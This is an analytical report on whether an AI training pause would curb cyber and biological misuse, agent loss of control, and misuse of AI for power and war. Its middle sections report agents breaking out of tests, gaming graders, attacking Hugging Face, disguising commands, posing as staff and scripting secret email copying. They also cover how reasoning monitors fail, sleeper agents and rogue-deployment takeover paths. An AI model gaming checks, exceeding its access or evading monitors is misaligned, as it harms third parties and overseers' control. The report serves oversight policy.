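Real targets are often harder to break into than AISI's simulated networks. Nobody was defending those networks, and the tests didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

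In September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had used that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. When experts tried Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections, it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

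The security company Irregular also tested the model, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use Astra to endanger real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52 per cent on tasks that involve evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two assessments may be compatible, since finding a flaw in a browser is only one part of breaking into an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

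Hackers already use AI in real attacks. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned groups were using ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses language models to carry out intrusions automatically. They had used it since at least August against targets in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Three days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Google warned that hackers were using AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs and build an attack on it. Companies that are slow to install updates are therefore in more danger than before. The warnings do not show how many of these attacks would have failed without AI.

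Open-weight models can't be recalled once people have copies, but they are somewhat less capable than frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that they may not replicate such a large jump on the same schedule. But open models are cheaper to run. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

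### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

In mid-November, a series of failures hit American banking, aviation and government systems within a week. The worst was on 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours because of communication problems between control centres. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. According to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17*, people on social media were meanwhile predicting a global cyberattack on 17 November that would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet for three months. When more companies reported failures on the 17th, some people took the rumour seriously.

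The organisations themselves gave ordinary technical explanations:

| Date | System | Cause given by its operator |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A software bug dating from July, extra traffic and reduced capacity, which together overloaded the servers |
| 13 November | US air traffic control | Too much data and an unstable network after the installation of a new router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
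| 17 November | Apple | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network | A temporary fault during routine maintenance |

Officials denied that anyone had attacked these systems. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and coordinated action by a foreign state. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98 per cent certain it was not a cyberattack. Microsoft found no evidence that AI was involved in its outage, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool had played no part in the flight halt. But four days after the halt, Duffy said its root cause was still unclear.

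It is more plausible that AI contributed indirectly. Clayton blamed the outages on organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, added that AI now finds flaws so fast that organisations are trying to repair many at once, which strains systems that were never built for it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also attributes some of the failures to rushed patches. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected this had happened at the NSA.

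*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) claims more than the evidence supports. It relays a Washington Sun report that unnamed sources from Wall Street and the NSA told Congress the outages had been triggered by updates meant to stop AI-assisted attacks. The banks' and the NSA's public statements don't confirm this. No flaw found by AI is mentioned among the causes in the table, and Microsoft's explanation fits the theory poorly.

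Outside experts disagree about whether so many failures could be unrelated. T.J. Marlin, who runs the software company Guardrail Technologies, suspects a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, considers a common cause very unlikely but can't rule it out. By 22 November The Guardian was describing the failures as coincidental. Its article *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) traced the flight halt to a single faulty router in Arkansas and cited experts who blamed the wider problem on decades-old infrastructure and rapid AI-driven patching.

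If rushed patches did cause some of the outages, that damage came from people using existing models to defend themselves. A pause on training would have delayed the next model, which would probably find more flaws, but it would not have prevented that damage, because people would have kept finding flaws with the models they already had.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Causing a biological or chemical catastrophe takes physical work as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the physical work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with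 the companies' misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

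The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so the results can't establish whether a novice could make a weapon from start to finish.

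The trial also can't show how much the models of 2026 would help, or what a skilled user could do with them. As Hong and colleagues point out, novices often can't tell when a model is wrong or think of the right follow-up question, while a trained biologist can. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

Anthropic's evidence concerns newer models and more skilled users. The company uses two thresholds: a model passes the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as past the first threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the second, but was much less sure of this than with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that "unsafeguarded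 Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it can help them do significantly more than they could without it.

In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists produced better plans than all three teams with specialists. This suggests the model can substitute for some specialist knowledge, though six teams is a small sample. In a separate trial on catastrophic biological attacks, every plan had critical gaps. Chemists who used the model judged that it made up for some of the expertise they lacked, but it could not overcome the practical obstacles to a large attack. The model also produced few original ideas, and its assessments of its plans tended to be too optimistic.

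Anthropic did not test any of the designs in a laboratory. It is also reporting on its own product, although it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this particular danger. In September it placed the newer Mythos 5.1 between the same two thresholds, "with some uncertainty".

These findings don't contradict Hong's, because Hong and colleagues measured what hands-on work beginners could do, whereas Anthropic mostly measured what trained scientists could plan with a model about a year newer. A pause would leave Mythos 5.1 available to anyone who could get past its safeguards or steal its weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. But a pause that started now would prevent developers from training a model that clearly passed the second threshold, which might be its main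 benefit against this kind of attack.

### Would a pause favour attackers or defenders?

A pause would give defenders time to catch up. AISI describes the months between a closed model and an equally capable open-weight one as "preparation time", when defenders can use the closed model to repair flaws before attackers have one as good. At present, new models keep adding to defenders' work. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year.

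The opposing argument is that a pause would deny defenders the models that could repair software flaws, while attackers kept using the models they already have. Whether a pause helps defenders depends on how many new flaws the next models would reveal and how much they would speed up repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that today's models reveal 1,000 serious flaws in a country's essential software, and engineers can repair 100 a month. With a pause, they finish in ten months. Without one, new models reveal another 125 flaws a month, and the backlog grows if repairs don't speed up. If the new models double the repair rate to 200 a month, the backlog shrinks by 75 a month and is gone after about 13 months, so a pause is still quicker. If they triple it to 300, the engineers finish in under six months, and a pause would slow them down.

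The answer depends on whether better models would speed up repairs more than they added to the work. If Clayton and Warner are right about November's outages, organisations are having more trouble installing repairs safely than finding flaws. A more capable model could test a repair before anyone installed it, but it couldn't quickly replace a decades-old computer system or give a hospital permission to switch one off.

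Defenders have also not yet made full use of existing models. During a two-week trial, AISI staff used several frontier models to examine a test version of their research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Other organisations could do the same without waiting for a better model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at first, so giving full access to more of the defenders it trusts could help them even during a pause.

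Defenders' advantage would not last indefinitely, however, because open models could catch up with the best closed ones during a pause. Defenders would need to make most of their repairs before then. If the hardwired pause made inference cheaper, attackers could also afford the longer runs that improved results in AISI's tests.

Biological defence is slower than cyber defence. Better AI might help scientists design vaccines and treatments, and a pause would delay that help. But after an attack, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which takes far longer than sending out a software update. Some of the most useful protection doesn't need better AI. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the requested sequence before shipping. Such checks work only if nearly every supplier makes them, and Anthropic's tests suggest that current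 models can sometimes design orders that pass some of them. A pause would give governments more time to extend and improve the checks. The case for a pause is therefore stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, where better models might help defenders quickly.

### What would reduce misuse during a pause?

Developers could limit who gets the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and reserves Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a few testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. These arrangements give a bank's security team a better tool than an anonymous criminal can buy. A treaty could make such limits compulsory, so that criminals couldn't switch to the least careful company.

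Badly designed limits can hurt defenders. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind, the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June also led to the suspension of Mythos 5. The partners who were using Mythos 5 to protect critical software lost access to it.

Safeguards can also act while a model is being used. When Fable 5's filters detect a risky question about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass it to a less capable model. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch what gets through. Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

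Developers could keep improving these defences during a pause, without having to adapt them to a more capable model every few months. A treaty would need to allow this work. Teaching a model to refuse more reliably changes its weights, so MIRI's limits on further training would apply to such training.

Limits on inference would be a cruder tool. Models get further in AISI's simulated attacks when they have more tokens, so a cap on each customer's use would make long attacks harder. But attackers could spread the work over several accounts, and the cap would also hinder defenders, who need long runs to search large programs for flaws. A company could lift the cap for customers it had vetted, but it could not impose one on open models running on other people's hardware.

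Better-defended systems would help against every attacker, including those who use open models. AISI recommends regular security updates, strict access controls, and detailed logs. November's outages are a reason to install updates in stages and keep a working earlier version ready, because a faulty update can also shut down a bank. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, argues that if a small human error can bring down such systems, a deliberate attack could do so more easily. Essential services therefore need backups and procedures that staff can follow without computers.

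Governments can defend against biological weapons by detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling protective equipment, and maintaining factories that can switch quickly to new tests and vaccines. They would have reason to pay for these defenses even without AI, because natural epidemics require them too. The defenses take years to build, so a short pause would help most if governments started the work before the pause began.

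## Could AI agents already in use still escape human control?

AI agents have already escaped human control for days at a time. A ban on training would have prevented only some of these escapes, because most happened while people were testing existing models. People have stopped the agents so far, but researchers disagree about how long that will remain possible.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This definition includes systems that are not superintelligent and cases in which people later regain control.

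### What happened in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face originated in training. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, including one it calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI meant most of the agents in these runs to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not realise how significant it was and let cybersecurity tests resume after repairs.

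The attack grew out of those tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed the program would check how they had got them, and the attack did not improve their scores.

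The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten*.

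Anthropic's incidents involved fewer agents. In tests mistakenly connected to the internet, its Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Opus 4.7 reached a business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information.

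The UK's AISI had a similar problem while testing models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

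On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the research company Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. Some agents posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model behind the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

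The most recent disclosure, on 18 November, was that an OpenAI agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but isn't sure.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Stage | Would a ban on training have prevented it? |
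|---|---|---|---|
| April–July | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Testing | No |
| May | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems | Probably testing | Probably not |
| May–June | OpenAI agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | Training | Yes |
| June | An OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Training or testing | Only if it was in training |
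| June | OpenAI agents left messages on the website DSeWiki | Training or testing | Only if they were in training |
| 8–19 July | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Testing | No |
| 25–28 July | Agents in AISI's tests targeted real people and organisations | Testing | No |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent got past a network filter and queried a chatbot | Training | Yes |
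| 20 October | Trajectory Labs' agents probed Epoch AI's website | Testing | No |
| Disclosed 18 November | An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email | Unclear | Only if it was in training |

The Gemini and Medicare incidents come from Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, and the DSeWiki incident from SiliconANGLE.

The last column assumes that all training stopped just before each incident. An earlier ban would have prevented more. If it had begun in April, OpenAI could not have carried out the May and June training that contributed to Internal Model 1, the main model behind the July attack. A ban that began now would come too late to prevent the training that produced Astra or Mythos 5. It would still help indirectly, because companies do much of their riskiest testing on new models and would have few new ones to test.

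MIRI's draft treaty would not rule out escapes during training, because it allows some further training of existing models with approval. Agents can break out during a small training run as well as a large one, although inspectors would be present for the approved runs.

### Are agents safer in ordinary use?

None of the incidents in the table clearly happened while a customer was using a finished product. One reason is that companies add safeguards before they sell a model. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

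Customers may also be missing incidents. OpenAI and AISI took days to notice that agents had escaped from their tests. According to Risky Business' *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky*, an ordinary company probably wouldn't notice a rented model leaving its internal network.

Estimates of how often agents misbehave vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. METR documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.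 These figures measure different things, and publicity after July probably led people to report more incidents.

### Why the same model can become more dangerous

A pause would keep a model's weights fixed, but companies could still increase the danger by running more copies of it, assigning it longer tasks or giving it access to more of their systems.

In July, the number of agents mattered a great deal. Wijk and colleagues found that agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. This did not require training a better model. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Agents could also leave notes for one another, so later ones could continue earlier ones' work.

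Longer tasks give an agent more chances to try something forbidden when permitted methods fail. OpenAI says the agents that drove the July attack used an enormous amount of reasoning effort. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. A company that leaves an agent working for days on a badly specified job could create similar conditions by accident.

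An agent's mistakes can do more damage when it has wider access, for example if it can send emails, move money or change a company's passwords instead of only drafting emails. Several American banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them, according to Hindustan Times.

Growth in use can also cancel out better safeguards. The expected number of incidents is

number of tasks × chance of an incident per task.

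Suppose agents do a million tasks a day, and each task has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident. That gives ten incidents a day on average. Safeguards that made each task a hundred times less likely to cause an incident would reduce this to one every ten days, but if people then gave agents a hundred times as many tasks, there would be ten a day again.

### Could an agent copy itself and hide?

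To survive outside its owner's control, an agent would have to obtain its model's weights, find hardware that could run them, and keep the copy running without anyone removing it. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested these abilities separately, using 20 kinds of task. Given ten tries, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed on 15 of the 20 kinds, but on only 9 when tested on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weakly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

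The AISI researchers concluded in April 2025 that the models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. Models have since become much better at breaking into networks, so the result is weak evidence about Astra or Mythos 5. But completing a whole escape while defenders are trying to stop it is harder than succeeding at separate tasks.

Developers can watch for an escape with software that monitors the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. In July this reasoning was often revealing. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered whether the goal justified it. OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that system after studying this incident, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

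A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These were older models answering fairly short questions, and a model may have to write down more of its reasoning to plan a long attack.

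Training can make such monitoring less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. A pause would help because a model whose weights don't change can't learn to hide its reasoning in this way.

Agents could still tamper with records during a pause. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but human investigators read the same records.

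### Could people lose control for good?

Today's most capable agents depend on data centres that people can switch off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down an AI system this way as relatively straightforward, as long as the system has not spread beyond those data centres. A system spread across many personal computers would be much harder to remove, but few of these could run a large model.

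The July swarm was also disorganised. Agents got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others transferring private data. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent copying a model's weights out of the company. After discovering the swarm, OpenAI began stopping the tests and quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is much less reassured. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She worries about a "rogue deployment", in which agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company. They would not need to find hardware elsewhere because they would keep using the company's. They could weaken the company's monitoring, draw newer models into the swarm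 and gradually gain control of AI development as staff handed over more work. In August 2026, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within six months.

Much of this scenario depends on further training, which a pause would prevent if it held. Cotra's estimate assumes that capabilities will keep advancing extremely fast, and the scenario's later steps require more capable models to join the swarm. But she made the estimate before OpenAI released Astra, so a pause that began now might still leave in use a model close to the level she fears.

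Cotra also points out that the July agents made little effort to hide from people. Investigators might have found less if the agents had tried to hide, and a later swarm that did so could do more damage before anyone noticed it. Amodei has warned of an internet-wide botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Losses that large would be a catastrophe even if engineers eventually removed every copy.

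Open-weight models would make recovery even harder, because nobody can recall the copies. An agent running on such a model would need only suitable hardware and would not have to steal its own weights. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of the July agents.

### What a pause would have to add

**Limits on internal use.** A treaty could start with agents inside AI companies, because the largest known incident began there. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its Astra-class models' written reasoning whenever they use tools, including outside training and tests. Governments could require the same of every developer. They could also limit how many agents work together, how long they run, and which systems they can enter without a person's approval.

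Developers could also make tests safer by running the riskiest ones on machines that can't reach the internet, and by letting agents report that a task is impossible without lowering their score. But researchers told Axios that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss much of the danger. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for compulsory testing before release and a ban on selling models that fail. But the July attack happened during testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

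Outside investigators could check how companies use their models internally. OpenAI has started a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Under a treaty, investigators would need the power to choose what they examine.

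California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI denies systematic neglect and argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem the whole industry shares.

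A treaty would have to define which incidents companies must report, including failed attempts, and how soon. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and study their training data. Governments might also have to protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to look less closely for incidents.

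**The ability to shut systems down.** After July, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. California alleges that in the 20 September incident, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI may not have classed that alert as severe. Two hours is still a long time when agents can share what they find with hundreds of others, and an automatic stop would have been faster.

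Governments would also need a plan for agents that had left the company's servers. Barnett and colleagues suggest identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and job platforms to make it harder for a rogue agent to get money and computers. If it spread anyway, the remaining options include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, which would cause great harm and might not work.

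**Controls on inference.** Scher and colleagues focused their draft on training because controls on inference would be more invasive. Those controls would become necessary to address loss of control once an existing agent could keep running despite its owner's efforts to stop it, or could hide well enough that the owner never tried. Governments could not safely wait for an agent to do this in the real world. Barnett and colleagues propose defining dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous replication, in advance and attaching a required response to each.

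Inspectors could begin with agents that have broad access and run in large numbers, without covering everyone's conversations, because an agent that can run code and use passwords is more dangerous than a chatbot that only answers questions. But if an ordinary copy of a model could escape and survive, inspectors would have to control all inference on that model. That would mean supervising the data centres that run it if the model is closed, and could mean monitoring privately owned computers if its weights are open. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring privately owned computers as far from ready.

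## Would a pause prevent concentration of power, war or mass unemployment?

A pause would delay the worst forms of concentration of power, war and mass unemployment, because nobody could gain the overwhelming advantage that superintelligence might bring. It would do much less about the forms that existing models already allow. Governments could still use those models to watch their citizens and pick military targets, and employers could use them to replace staff. A pause would also create new dangers, because someone would need wide powers to enforce it. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, allows armed attacks on data centres.

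### Seizing and keeping power

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which police and soldiers restrain a government: they can overthrow it, or let others do so, and they can refuse its orders. AI that replaced them would weaken both restraints. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out how a small group might use such AI to take over a country:

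- Open loyalty: a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Secret loyalty: the chief executive of an AI company has its models build successors with a hidden allegiance, and the army later puts those successors in charge of its robots.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep for themselves AI that is better than any expert at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

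Coup plotters might need to control only part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model and gradually start using it for their own purposes.

According to Forethought, all of this requires AI much more advanced than the models of early 2025. Models have improved since then, but they still can't replace an army, so a pause would probably prevent such coups for as long as it held. The main risk a pause would leave open is secret loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Giving an existing model a hidden goal would probably take far less than 10^22 FLOP, so a company wouldn't have to report it under MIRI's draft. Forethought recommends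 auditing models for hidden loyalties, and governments would need to do that during a pause too. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a milder bias that already exists, in which some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

Surveillance doesn't require a new model. Suppose a government collects every text message in a country of 50 million people, at 1,000 tokens per person per day, and has an open model with 70 billion weights read them all. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so one day's messages require

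2 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^10) = 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

About 200 H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could read the messages of 50 million people. The chips would cost about $6 million at 2025 prices, and they could also write propaganda. MIRI's draft would put them in a monitored building, but the inspectors there would be looking for training, and reading messages is inference. The government would still need access to the messages and police to act on the results. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would produce 50,000 innocent suspects, though that might not deter a dictator.

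*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts that it will lead to one also has to explain how the power would become harmful and why nobody could correct it. In a democracy, legislators can still act. For example, Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill to bar the US Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Where courts and legislatures are weak, a ban on training would not take away the AI systems the government already uses.

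A pause would also protect whoever had the best models when it began. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leading country or company could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation in its favour. During a pause, today's leaders would have years to do this without a rival building a better model. But their lead would stop growing, and open models might gradually catch up, so the risk would be greatest early in the pause. It would last longer if governments also restricted open models. Forethought's advice to share strong models with several independent groups would reduce the risk, especially if those groups included courts, legislatures and opposition parties.

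### AI in war today

American forces already use AI to find targets. Maven, a system built by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, marks possible targets and suggests which weapons to use. SoylentNews quotes a senior official as saying that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. About 20 people using it have reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person team in the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have

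20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

per target. Critics raised this problem at a hearing in Washington in September, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The Pentagon is preparing to give AI a larger role in military targeting. A person now initiates each action, but in the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. It also warns that future wars may be so fast that American forces need completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

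Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the target. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether the new systems killed more civilians than the old ones.

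Some weapons may already select their own targets. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators steered it towards the station, and onboard software then apparently picked out the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). In the wreckage, investigators identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a drone. MIRI's draft would not restrict such a weapon, because recognising a propane tank doesn't take a frontier model and a drone carries far less computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring starts.

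AI can also mislead commanders. According to War on the Rocks, AI produced a false intelligence report this spring that almost led to war between the United States and China, while American forces were fighting Iran. The article also cites research in which some language models tended to favour nuclear options in simulated crises.

A ban on frontier training would not regulate any of these uses, so armed forces could keep expanding them. Maven has more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, according to SoylentNews. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that an arms race rewards speed and lethality, so militaries hand over more decisions to AI until their operations become too complex for people to oversee. A pause might strengthen that incentive, because generals who could no longer expect better models might seek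 an advantage by giving existing ones more authority.

Governments would need separate rules for weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and scheduled a review conference in Geneva for 16–20 November to consider next steps, according to Outlook India. The United States and China could also put in writing the understanding on human control that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting.

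### Would a pause remove a reason to strike first?

If the United States seemed about to build a superintelligence that could disarm China, Chinese leaders might attack before it was ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses weapons that such an AI might make possible, including a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another largely because they expect retaliation. The paper notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that an attack is more tempting because a state might use conventional or cyber weapons and expect a limited response.

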